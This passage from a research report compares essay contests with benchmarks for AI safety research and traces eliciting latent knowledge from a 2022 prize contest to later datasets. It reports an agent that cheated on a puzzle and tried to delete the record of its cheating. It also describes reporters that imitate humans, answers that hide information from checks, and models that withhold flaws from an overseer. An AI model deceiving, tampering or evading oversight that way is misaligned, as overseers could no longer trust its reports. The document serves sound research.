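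In the entry that won the $1,000 top prize, the agent had to solve a puzzle without writing a program, but it wrote one anyway. When the puzzle software detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file.

The organisers published the submissions and invited others to vary the prompts, which they hadn't done themselves. Varying the prompts would be useful because entrants could keep revising a scenario until the agent misbehaved. Researchers can rerun each case on a newer model, but the collection has no common score, so a researcher who reduces misbehaviour in one case has no agreed way to compare the result with someone else's. The judging criteria also included "viral potential" because the organisers wanted to raise public awareness, which a striking story can do without being a good test.

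Researchers will probably make little use of some of these artifacts, just as they made little use of about half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined. Judges can't easily predict which artifacts others will adopt.

### A contest with scores and papers

The ARC Prize is a contest about AI capabilities, but it has both formats. Teams can compete for the highest score on its benchmark, ARC-AGI, or submit papers for judges to assess. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

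*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 scored entries, which it describes as similar to the year before. The number of papers rose from 47 to 90. If the ranking were the main attraction, one might have expected the scored track to grow at least as fast.

The difference may have other causes. The best paper won $50,000, twice the prize for the best score. The organisers had also replaced the puzzles with a harder set, which may have discouraged some teams, and interest in AI reasoning was growing. Two years are too few to separate these explanations. The paper track is also not an essay contest as defined here, because the winning papers describe methods that their authors ran on the puzzles. It is therefore better evidence that judged writing can do well alongside an artifact than that it can do well alone.

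The winning solutions also became artifacts, since all of them are open-source. In 2025, the top-scoring team built on the code of the 2024 winners, ARChitects, who came second with a new system. But the ARC Prize runs every year, and its organisers keep making new puzzles. An artifact from a one-time contest would not have these advantages.

### Prizes in other fields

Larger studies of prizes outside AI also suggest that recognition may attract researchers even without a dataset, but those prizes differ from essay contests in important ways.

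Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes that committees awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 topics. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize. The topics had to match in each of those years on six measures, including papers, citations, new researchers and researchers who stayed.

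They then compared the two groups' growth after the prize, using the difference between the logarithms of their sizes. After ten years, the difference in papers was 0.3351, so the prizewinning topics were producing e^0.3351 = 1.40 times as many papers as their matches. They also had 37 percent more new researchers and 55 percent more who stayed. The gap in growth began the year after the prize, and funding from the National Institutes of Health doesn't seem to explain it. But 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

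Jin and colleagues describe the link as non-causal. A committee may recognise that a recent discovery will open up a field before the number of papers rises. Matching on past growth can't remove that advantage. By the E-value formula, a hidden feature could account for the ratio of 1.40 if it were 2.15 times as common among prizewinning topics and multiplied the number of later papers by 2.15. An important new discovery might well meet both conditions. Topics also grew more when the prize was for recent work, which is consistent with this explanation.

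These prizes honour work that scientists have already done, often on established topics. Essay contests require new work by a deadline and have much less prestige. If the results carry over at all, they support a respected annual award for published safety research more than a one-time call for proposals.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies prizes that, like an essay contest, asked for new work. The Royal Agricultural Society of England announced prizes for farm machinery a year before each annual show. Between 1839 and 1939 it received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. Brunt and colleagues matched the entries with British patents and tested whether a type of machinery gained more patents when the Society offered prizes for it. They also looked at renewed patents, since owners are more likely to pay to renew valuable ones.

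From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes between three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. Because the schedule decided which field got a prize, it is less likely that the Society simply offered prizes where inventors were already making progress, a selection problem that also affects leaderboards. Progress in harvesting machines, for example, was unlikely to speed up every third year by coincidence. The effects of money prizes and gold medals on entries and patents were even larger during this period. The rotation makes this stronger evidence of causation than Jin and colleagues have.

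Gold medals attracted the most entries, and the prize money covered, on average, only about a third of the price of one winning machine. Inventors valued the medal partly as advertising. That fits Slepnev's view that his contest needed prestige more than money.

The prizes may also have drawn inventors away from other machinery. In their 2011 working paper, Brunt and colleagues wrote that such shifts could not explain the increase in innovation. The version published a year later, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), makes the weaker claim that the shifts explain only part of it.

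Entrants to these shows brought working machines. Engineers tested ploughs with an instrument that measured how much force it took to pull them, the public could inspect the machines, and the judges published detailed reports. The shows were therefore closer to SafeBench or the ARC Prize than to an essay contest. They were also expensive, which was a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions.

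*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes, which suggests a limit to what such contests attract. At first, the Society refused to reward patented inventions, so an inventor often had to choose between a patent and a prize. The AI Alignment Prize required no such choice, because researchers could enter papers they were publishing anyway. That made it easy for established researchers to enter, but it also means that much of their winning work may have been produced even without the prize.

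## Eliciting latent knowledge: one problem with a contest and then datasets

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. ELK was the subject of an essay contest in early 2022, and two groups of researchers published datasets for it in 2023. Following one problem through both formats avoids comparing a measurable topic with a conceptual one. But it means comparing different years, and language models improved a great deal in between. The datasets may also have changed the question researchers were trying to answer.

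### The tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system protects a diamond in the vault by operating doors and traps that are too complicated for people to control. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a possible plan. The system searches through many plans and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

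Some footage looks good only because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A person watching it would approve the plan. But to predict the footage so accurately, the predictor must have represented the fact that the picture would be there. That information is latent knowledge because it exists inside the model but doesn't appear in the output.

To get at it, developers could add a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answered correctly in hard ones. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

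- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. When a thief covers the camera without leaving a trace, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

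Extra cameras would help against a clumsy thief, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A system that can find very sophisticated plans might find one that fools every camera at once.

ELK is partly a conceptual problem. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows" and don't expect one until someone solves the problem, so they consider only clear cases, such as a diamond that is plainly no longer in the room. They also thought the problem was tractable. Christiano put the chance that a complete solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

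### A contest decided by counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues study ELK as a game between two players. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a human simulator or some other dishonest reporter. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, and one is enough to defeat the proposal. The aim is to find a method for which nobody can think of a counterexample.

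They had two main reasons for insisting on the worst case. First, a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, when there would be no time to develop another. Second, arguing on paper is fast, and they expected to reject many methods that way in the time it would take to program and test one.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, then invited the public to act as builders. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every known counterexample, so that the judges had to invent a new one to break it. The maximum of $50,000 was for a promising idea that the Center had not considered. Later entries also had to deal with any new counterexample the Center posted during the contest.

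This made the contest a little like a benchmark that gets harder over time. But only the Center's staff could decide whether a proposal passed, and they stopped regular judging after the deadline in February 2022. Nobody ran the proposed algorithms, so this was an essay contest in the sense this report uses.

The judges received 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the maximum the contest offered.

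Sam Marks won $20,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and the final results credit Marks with an idea about continuity. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts to put a screen in front of the camera, each faster than the last, and only the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator answers almost the same way about both. A human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine cases but still there in the tenth. Developers might therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

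The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change but can reverse its meaning. With this predictor, an honest reporter's answers would also jump, and the penalty might favour the human simulator.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* describes a prize-winning proposal of a more common type, in which the predictor has to make its predictions using the reporter's answers. A human simulator leaves out information about what really happened, so a predictor that relied on it would predict badly. The judges' objection to proposals of this type was that a reporter might hide the missing information in its answers. It could encode the information in a harmless detail that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Simple consistency checks would catch some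 codes, but the judges could imagine others that would get through.

Most submissions explored approaches that the Center had already considered, and its staff were surprised by how much the entries overlapped. The staff grouped about 90 percent of the entries into families and summarised them, with a counterexample for each family, but did not publish every entry. Like Snyder's proof about corrigibility, the counterexamples are reusable. A researcher can check a new training method against them years later, though only by argument.

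### What the organisers and winners did next

The organisers, the Alignment Research Center, continued to work on theory. Later in 2022, they released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. They described this formalisation as an open problem central to their approach to ELK. The paper continued work on the original question, but it doesn't count as sustained research by outsiders because it came from the organisers.

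Several winners moved towards experiments. Assuming that people with the same name are the same person, at least four of the roughly thirty people credited in the results later worked on ELK with real models, or on something close to it:

- Nate Thomas co-wrote one of the 2023 papers that introduced datasets.
- Sam Marks published a study with Max Tegmark in 2023 on how language models represent truth, and later co-wrote studies on extracting secrets from models.
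- Dmitrii Krasheninnikov co-wrote a 2024 paper on models that show an ability only when the user gives a password.
- Mary Phuong is the last author of an October 2026 paper on test models for ELK.

The contest may have steered them towards the subject, but some winners were probably already committed to safety research, as with the AI Alignment Prize. Still, some of the people who entered the essay contest also built the artifacts.

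### Two sets of artifacts

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets. The one closest to the original vault scenario consists of short Python programs. Each starts with a diamond in a vault, and a "protector" and a "robber" then take actions that may change the vault. The program then measures how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints them.

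In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness. The protector has rewritten the parts of the program that report shine and print the contents, so all three measurements falsely indicate that the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. A real positive has the same measurements, but the diamond is still in the vault.

A detection method can learn from 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 percent are fake positives that aren't labeled as fake. The method is judged by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a method gives two real positives scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake ones 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four possible pairs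 correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

The methods that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. This left room for others to improve, as benchmark builders are usually advised to do. Another of the four datasets is further from the original problem. It contains stories in which an AI system has to earn a certain profit and may deceive an auditor, and it uses GPT-4's judgment as the ground truth for whether the system succeeded.

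*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, December 2023) introduced 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and 96 models trained on them, one for each pairing of a dataset with one of eight existing language models. Each model gives the right answer when the name "Alice" appears in the question and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model that sees "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

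The researchers then used probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to look for the right answer inside the model while it was answering as Bob. In the hardest test, they trained a probe only on Alice's easiest questions and tried it on Bob's hardest. Alice always answers correctly, so a probe trained on her questions might learn to detect either the truth or whatever the model is about to answer. These two possibilities are a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

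Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on the right answers to Alice's questions. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. In the harder test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75 percent corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.785.

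Results varied widely around the average. The method recovered 92 percent of the gap on sentiment questions but only 40 percent on science questions. On two datasets, the floor and ceiling were so close that the percentage means little.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that warns when the model's internal activity looks unusual, without producing the right answer. They trained it only on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. They credit the general approach to a 2022 proposal by Christiano, one of the contest's organisers, so his idea was among those that other people could now test.

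### Later use of the datasets

Mallen and colleagues describe the tampering benchmarks as similar in aim but built their own, partly because they wanted models that had learned the right answers during training. Many later researchers have also made new test models. Some trained a model to keep a secret, some used models that censor political subjects, and others used models that show an ability only after a password. These studies appeared between 2024 and 2026, so research under the ELK name or a similar one has continued.

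The most recent work is *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), released this October. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Here the model looks for flaws in software and withholds those that a weaker overseer would probably miss. Finke and colleagues argue that a good test model must withhold selectively, keep doing so when people try to get the answer out of it, and still have the knowledge it is withholding. They found that earlier test models usually lacked at least one of these properties. They have released their model, data and code.

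Finke and colleagues cite the quirky models as earlier work but don't compare their own models with them. They don't cite the tampering benchmarks. In AI more broadly, Ott and colleagues found the same gap between citing a benchmark and using it.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does report results on a "Quirky LM" dataset, but it describes the dataset as 1,200 factual questions. That doesn't match what Mallen and colleagues released, so the scores are hard to interpret. The paper also credits Mallen and colleagues with introducing ELK, which Christiano and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. In this case the dataset paper has replaced the original statement of the problem, and its users seem not to know where the problem came from.

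### What the dates support

Work on ELK continued between the contest and the datasets. The dates therefore give limited support to the idea that interest faded after the contest and the datasets revived it, which a funder might conclude from the number of papers alone. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to find a model's knowledge without labelled answers, by looking for a pattern inside the model in which a statement and its negation are opposites. Mallen and colleagues later included it among the methods they compared. The Center's paper on independence and Christiano's proposal on unusual activity also came before the datasets.

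If the datasets had revived the field, one would also expect more later researchers to have used them. The design may have mattered more than the data. Mallen and colleagues showed that one can train a model to give wrong answers on cue, which gives the experimenter an answer key, and many later studies do something similar. A citation count would not distinguish researchers who borrowed this idea from those who had it independently.

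The datasets may instead have reflected an interest that was growing anyway because language models were improving. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models were then too weak to test some of the problems they worried about. Two years later, a small group could train dozens of models to give wrong answers even though the models had learned the right ones. Mallen and colleagues also had a practical motive, since AI assistants had begun to agree with their users' misconceptions. At about the same time, other groups were studying how to train strong models with mistaken labels and how to detect hidden bad behaviour in models. Finke and colleagues cite newer developments, including systems that find software flaws better than almost any person.

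Some of this later research would surely have happened without either dataset. Christiano and colleagues say that many researchers had already pointed out similar problems during the previous ten years, mostly in theoretical writing. Between 2021 and 2023, the supply of models on which to study the question changed more than interest in it did.

There is also good evidence that the earlier writing made the datasets possible. Roger and colleagues say the toy scenario in the ELK report inspired their diamond programs, which keep its vault and robber. Mallen and colleagues say their work extends Christiano and colleagues' approach, and they test whether a probe trained on easy questions still works on hard ones, which was the report's starting point. On this view, essays and datasets are stages of work on one problem, because someone had to explain how a model's reports could differ from its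 latent knowledge before others could build an example.

The datasets' builders drew mainly on the report, which came out before the contest. Most of the entries explored ideas the Alignment Research Center already had, so the contest probably clarified the question less than the report did. It may have contributed most by helping more people understand the problem, which the Center described as one of the contest's major purposes. Nate Thomas is the most direct link between the contest and the datasets, since he won a prize and then co-wrote a dataset paper, but he was one of five authors.

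Christiano and colleagues hoped to find a method that seemed to work on paper and then begin testing it. Nobody found one, but other researchers built tests anyway.

If one format builds on the other, we can't give each a separate share of the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the datasets led to 10 papers a year from 2023, and that without the earlier writing nobody would have built them until 2025. The 20 papers from the first two years needed both the writing and the datasets. A funder who relied on a before-and-after comparison would credit all 20 to the datasets, and if they moved their money from essays to datasets, they might get neither the datasets nor the papers until 2025. Comparing only problems that already have a dataset would also hide the benefit of the writing, just as adjusting for later tractability hides part of the benefit of an artifact.

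The dates fit growing interest, and the view that formats are stages, better than they fit a revival. For a conceptual problem, a funder might therefore do best to pay for a clear statement of the question and reserve some money for a test environment. ELK is only one case, though, and an unusually favourable one, because the ELK report had already reduced the problem to an example that others could program.

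### Whether the datasets replaced the problem

All three readings assume that the contest and the datasets concerned the same problem, but there are serious reasons to doubt this. The contest's organisers wanted a method that would work in every case, while the datasets measure average performance on cases whose answers the experimenters already know.

| Version | Why the model's answer may be wrong | What counts as success |
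|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center contest, 2022 | Training may favour a reporter that answers as a person would | Nobody can describe a case in which the method fails |
| Roger and colleagues, 2023 | The measurements agree with one another but not with the facts | Real positives rank above fake ones |
| Mallen and colleagues, 2023 | The model has learned to make a particular mistake on cue | The probe recovers most of the gap |
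| Finke and colleagues, 2026 | The model deliberately withholds the answer | The overseer obtains the answer |

A detector can perform very well on average and still fail completely when it is used to choose a plan. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 real positives and 100 fake ones. It ranks 99 of the fakes below every real positive but gives the last fake the highest score of all, so its AUROC is 0.99. If the vault's AI system searches for the plan that the detector rates most highly, it will choose the one fake that the detector gets wrong. Performance on a random sample is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform against a system that searches for its errors, which is the kind of system Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

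The datasets also leave out what the contest's organisers considered the main difficulty. The Alignment Research Center asked entrants to assume that the predictor might understand the world so differently from us that translating between its understanding and ours would be extremely complicated. In the quirky models, a simple linear probe can often read the right answer, which suggests that the translation is easy in these models, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Even a perfect score would show only that probes work when the translation is easy.

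Mallen and colleagues could hardly have avoided this. They explain that experiments aren't practical on questions that human experts really can't answer, because nobody would know which method had succeeded. An ELK benchmark therefore has to use questions with known answers, even though the original problem is about questions that lack them.

By 2026 the question had changed again, with Finke and colleagues studying a model that knows it is withholding something. The contest's organisers had advised entrants not to worry about a predictor that had learned anything more complicated than straightforward inference, although entrants did have to consider whether their own training would encourage it. The wrong answers in the vault example come from a reporter that has learned to imitate people, so they don't require a predictor that wants to deceive. Deliberate withholding may be the more urgent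 problem now, but solving it wouldn't necessarily solve the contest's problem.

Sustained research, as defined here, has to be on the same question, so the result depends more on how broadly that question is defined than on any of the dates. If only the worst-case question counts, hardly any of the later outside work on ELK qualifies, and the datasets did not sustain research on the original problem. If any attempt to recover a model's hidden knowledge counts, the work has continued for more than four years.

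It also favours benchmarks in general. A benchmark comes with its own version of the question, so any paper that reports a score on it seems to be on topic. After an essay contest, a reader has to judge whether each later paper addresses the organisers' question. Benchmarks would therefore seem to keep researchers' attention longer even if both formats led to the same amount of work on the original problem.

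Defenders of the datasets can reply that a partial version of a problem may still help with the full one. A method that has to work in every case must also work on an easy one, so the datasets can rule methods out. The technique from Burns and colleagues recovered only 54 percent of the gap in the harder test. When it learned from all the examples without labels, as its inventors intended, it recovered 15 percent. Testing on the quirky models revealed this weakness quickly, without anyone having to imagine a strange predictor.

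The datasets also bear on whether ELK is easy in practice, an empirical question that Christiano and colleagues considered important. They acknowledge that many people expect it to be easy, because a reporter trained on easy questions may turn out to be honest on hard ones. The 75 percent figure is some evidence for this view, at least for small models and mistakes that experimenters introduced deliberately. Christiano and colleagues expected theory to help with such work even if nobody found a worst-case solution, since it would help experimenters know which failures to look for.

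Mallen and colleagues also point out that a probe no more accurate than a human expert is still useful if it makes different mistakes, because it adds information. Someone guarding a vault would rather have two sources that err on different occasions than only one source.

Neither the worst-case argument nor this reply fully answers the other. Christiano and colleagues feared methods that work well until AI systems outsmart people and then fail with little warning. Good results on today's models can't rule out such a failure, and they may make people less worried than they should be. The reply does show that the datasets were worth building. But a comparison of the two formats also needs to establish that the papers using those datasets are further work on the problem for which the Alignment Research Center offered prizes, and the reply doesn't show this.

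## How later work should be counted and compared

Someone has to read the papers that use ELK datasets to find out whether they continue the work of the ELK contest. Counting citations or leaderboard entries is much quicker but less fair, because it can make a leaderboard look more productive even when two problems have received the same amount of work. The comparison also needs problems that had neither a leaderboard nor an essay contest, and a way to account for selection. Even then, there are probably too few safety contests to detect a moderate effect.

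### How the usual counts favour leaderboards

A leaderboard records its own follow-up work, and that record can be very large. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to collect published results on data made up of linked items, extracting 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, or about 31 per paper. Counting results instead of papers therefore gives a total about 31 times as high. An essay contest produces nothing comparable to a result. It also isn't obvious what counts as one result. When Ritzert gave six models the same table of 26 results, they copied the numbers without error, but three of them left out the same nine rows.

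People may also keep using a dataset after they can no longer learn much from it about the question. Of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of graph datasets, 42.4 percent used an old group with known faults, such as test data leaking into training. In 57.3 percent of the papers that report results on Cornell, a dataset in that group, no graph method beats the best published score for a plain neural network, which ignores the links between items that the field exists to learn from. A count of papers would make research on Cornell look healthy despite these results.

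An essay's influence is harder to find. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that clearly refer to a discovery, and checked whether each paper cited the work that introduced it. On average, a founding paper had 0.98 uncited mentions for every citation, so a citation count would miss about half of the credit. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 uncited mentions per citation. Searching for an essay's original wording could also miss much of the later work, because for 78.8 percent of the 880 founding papers, the phrase now used for the discovery appears in neither the title nor the abstract.

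Those were famous papers, with an average of 434 citations, and Meng and colleagues call their figures for individual papers provisional. Few prize essays are so well known that researchers no longer cite them. An essay is more likely to have a problem with a change of name. Researchers can also mention a benchmark without citing it, but anyone who reports a score has to name the benchmark, so a text search will usually find their paper.

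The count of later work on ELK depends heavily on which research labels are included. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of safety work into research agendas. It lists 9 outputs under "extracting latent knowledge", 11 under detectors for lies and deception, and 5 under "heuristic explanations", a line of theory that the Alignment Research Center pursued after its contest. It lists a study of unusual activity in the quirky models under a heading on using AI to solve alignment. One could defend a count of either 9 or about 25 for that year.

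Speed adds to the bias, because testing a new model on an existing benchmark may take an hour, while a conceptual paper may take a year. Suppose two problems each receive eight serious studies in a year. The leaderboard problem also appears in 52 papers that only report a new model's score, while four of the eight studies on the essay problem don't cite the essay. The leaderboard then has 15 times as many citations as the essay (60 against 4), although researchers did the same amount of serious work on both problems.

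Researchers may also stop writing about a conceptual question because someone answered it or showed that it was badly posed. Snyder's proof that no agent can satisfy two attractive conditions on shutdown gives researchers good reason to stop looking for such an agent. Judging a contest by the number of later papers therefore makes it look worse for having produced a better answer. Work on a benchmark can also end because it succeeded, but the ranking shows when methods have reached the top score.

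### An outcome that treats both formats alike

A fairer measure would be the number of substantial works on the original question that outsiders publish in the fourth year after launch. Readers who don't know whether the problem had a leaderboard or an essay contest would judge which works count. The researcher should write down a rule for each part of this measure before looking at any later papers.

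The study should take the question from the launch document and restate it in a paragraph that doesn't mention a contest or a benchmark. ELK needs two such paragraphs, because later work on the worst-case question and on the broader one should be counted separately. If the two counts favor different formats, the study should report both.

Outsiders are people other than the organisers, judges and benchmark builders. Counting only outsiders' work would exclude some of the follow-up to the Inverse Scaling Prize, because the prize's organisers co-wrote it. Winners of essay contests are outsiders by this definition but benchmark builders are not, so including the winners' later work would favour essays. The study should give totals with and without it.

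The researcher should search for candidate works in the same way for every problem, covering both papers and forum posts and using both citations and later names for the problem. Readers then decide whether each work is a serious attempt at the question. A new defence against adversarial attacks would count even if its result is a single number, because someone spent months developing it, but a row in the table that accompanies a new commercial model would not. Readers could also roughly estimate the effort in researcher-months, so that an hour of testing doesn't count as much as a year of thought.

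Hiding the format from the readers is the least reliable step. An assistant can replace the names of benchmarks and contests with neutral labels, but a paper full of scores still looks like benchmark research. The researchers should therefore ask readers to guess each work's format. If there are equal numbers of each format and readers guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and readers who believe in benchmarks may have judged benchmark work more generously. Two people should read each work independently so that the researchers can report how often readers disagree.

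Language models could do some of the early sorting. Arb Research used them to filter more than 3,000 links, found that the models systematically left things out, and then went through the links by hand. Some errors still got through. A commenter whose group appears in the review pointed out that three titles listed for it didn't exist, although the links led to real work.

Finally, readers should record why work on a problem stopped. They could mark the problem as answered, badly posed or abandoned, and only abandoned problems would count against the format. This calls for judgement, and a contest's supporters will be tempted to call every abandoned problem answered. Readers who mark a problem as answered should therefore have to name the work that answered it.

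Three years is long enough for the initial excitement to pass, but conceptual work is slow, and some of it will appear later. The delay also rules out recent examples such as the Misalignment Bounty, which opened in August 2025 and doesn't begin its fourth year until August 2028.

### Problems that got neither format

A comparison of leaderboards with essay contests leaves out problems that had neither. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether both formats increased later work, neither did, or a contest used up people's interest and left a problem worse off. A funder who could spend the money on salaries instead needs to know this.

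Problems with neither a leaderboard nor an essay contest also show how much growth to expect without either one. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20 percent a year. At that rate, a problem that keeps its share of the field will get 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times as much work after three years. The organisers of a benchmark or prize for that problem might credit the extra 73 percent to it.

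The study needs a list of safety problems that someone drew up without regard to format. Arb Research's review is the closest available. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas. Its sources include papers with "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum. A researcher could check whether each agenda has ever had a leaderboard, an essay contest, both or neither.

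The researcher should sample agendas from the 2023 edition rather than the 2025 one, and follow all of them forward, including any that became inactive. Arb Research moves inactive agendas to a "Graveyard" at the end, so a problem that had an essay contest and then became inactive might not be among the 2025 agendas. Sampling only agendas that are still active would hide the outcome under study.

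The number of links in each edition of Arb Research's review can't be compared directly. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and Arb Research attributes the increase partly to searching harder. It also changes its categories every year, splitting some agendas and merging others. A researcher could take the problems from the old list but would have to count the later work afresh.

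Some problems would still be missing. Arb Research says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. The vaguest conceptual problems, which are most likely to get an essay contest or nothing, are therefore underrepresented. There is also no agenda for the robustness of image classifiers, which is RobustBench's subject, and some agendas are methods rather than problems. A few specialists could add the missing problems, provided they do so before anyone looks up which format each problem got.

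### Matching problems and following them over time

The easiest design pairs each leaderboard problem with an essay problem that was attracting the same amount of work before launch. This assumes that the paired problems would have continued to attract equal amounts of work if they had been given the same format. Jin and colleagues set a high standard for matching in their study of scientific prizes. They made 66 comparisons between their matched groups, covering the period up to and including the year of the prize, and found no significant difference.

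They could do this because they had thousands of topics with long histories. A safety problem may have had only two papers in the year before its leaderboard or contest launched, and it will match dozens of other problems with two papers, some easy to score and some hardly defined. Matching on past activity therefore controls for popularity much better than for measurability. Specialists would have to rate measurability separately, using documents written before the launch. A sensitivity bound could then show how strong any remaining difference would need to be to explain the result.

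Another option is to follow each problem before and after an artifact appears, as Furman and Stern did with cell lines that were transferred. Permanent features of a problem, such as how conceptual it is, then can't explain the change. The assumption is that without the artifact, work on the problem would have followed the same trend as work on the comparison problems. Benchmarks often won't meet this assumption because they tend to appear when interest is already rising, unlike the cell-line transfers.

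It would help to compare problems that had an artifact by a given year with problems that got one later. Every problem in the comparison would then be one for which someone could and did build a benchmark. The comparison would still assume that when a problem got its artifact was unrelated to how promising it was. That may be roughly true where a late grant or hire delayed the launch, but it is less plausible where nobody had yet worked out how to measure the problem.

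### Drawing lots and comparing near misses

A funder could avoid most of these difficulties by assigning problems at random. It would shortlist problems that all seem suitable for a shared artifact, pay for artifacts on half of them, and run an essay contest with the same budget for each of the rest. A third group of problems with neither would show whether the essay contests had any effect.

The design still assumes that an artifact for one problem doesn't affect work on another. Suppose two similar problems would each get 10 papers a year, and an artifact for one attracts 2 papers from the other. The funder would count 12 papers against 8, which looks like a 50 percent increase even though the total is still 20. The funder could limit this by pairing problems from different parts of the field, and should in any case check whether total output rose. Someone else may also build a benchmark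 for a problem in the essay group, which would make the artifacts look less effective than they are. The result would apply only to problems that made the shortlist.

Funders may dislike leaving such decisions to chance, since they believe they can tell good proposals from bad ones. A researcher could instead compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost. If judges score proposals out of 100 and fund those above 70, a proposal with 71 is probably much like one with 69. The comparison assumes that nobody adjusted the scores to get a favourite funded. It applies only to borderline proposals, and each round may have only a few.

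Comparing SafeBench's eight winners with its many losers would test what the prize money and publicity add to an existing benchmark, because every entrant had already built one. It could not show what a benchmark adds to research on the problem. To test that, the funder would have to judge proposals for benchmarks that don't exist yet and pay only the winners to build them. Some losers would find other money and build theirs anyway, which is another reason the difference between winners and losers might look too small.

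### Studying closures

If an artifact or a ranking sustains research, removing it should reduce that research. The closure of Papers with Code, the website where Ott and colleagues got their data, is an obvious case to study. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* dates the closure to around 24 or 25 July 2025. Meta, the site's owner, made one decision about thousands of benchmarks, so the closure can't have been a response to declining interest in any particular safety problem.

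When Papers with Code closed, most of the datasets remained where their makers had put them. Researchers can therefore use the closure to test how much a central ranking matters to people who still have the datasets, which wasn't possible in the studies of cell lines and mice. They could compare benchmarks that relied on the site to benchmarks that had their own leaderboards, such as RobustBench, assuming that both groups would have followed the same trend if the site had stayed open.

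The website was also the main record of the outcome. In its data alone, all benchmark research appears to stop in July 2025. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, write that some of the lost material can't be fully recovered, including links that people other than the papers' authors had added between papers and code. The loss may be smaller than this suggests. CodeSOTA hopes to replace the site and so has an interest in how people see the closure, but it directs readers to an archive of the old data, and Coursera also describes the data as still public. For the months after the closure, a researcher would have to extract results from the papers themselves, as Ritzert did.

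The interruption was also short. Niels (2026) writes in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that he launched a successor in May 2026, about ten months after the closure. Many papers that appeared in those months must have been under way before the July closure, so we can't learn much from this gap about research three years later.

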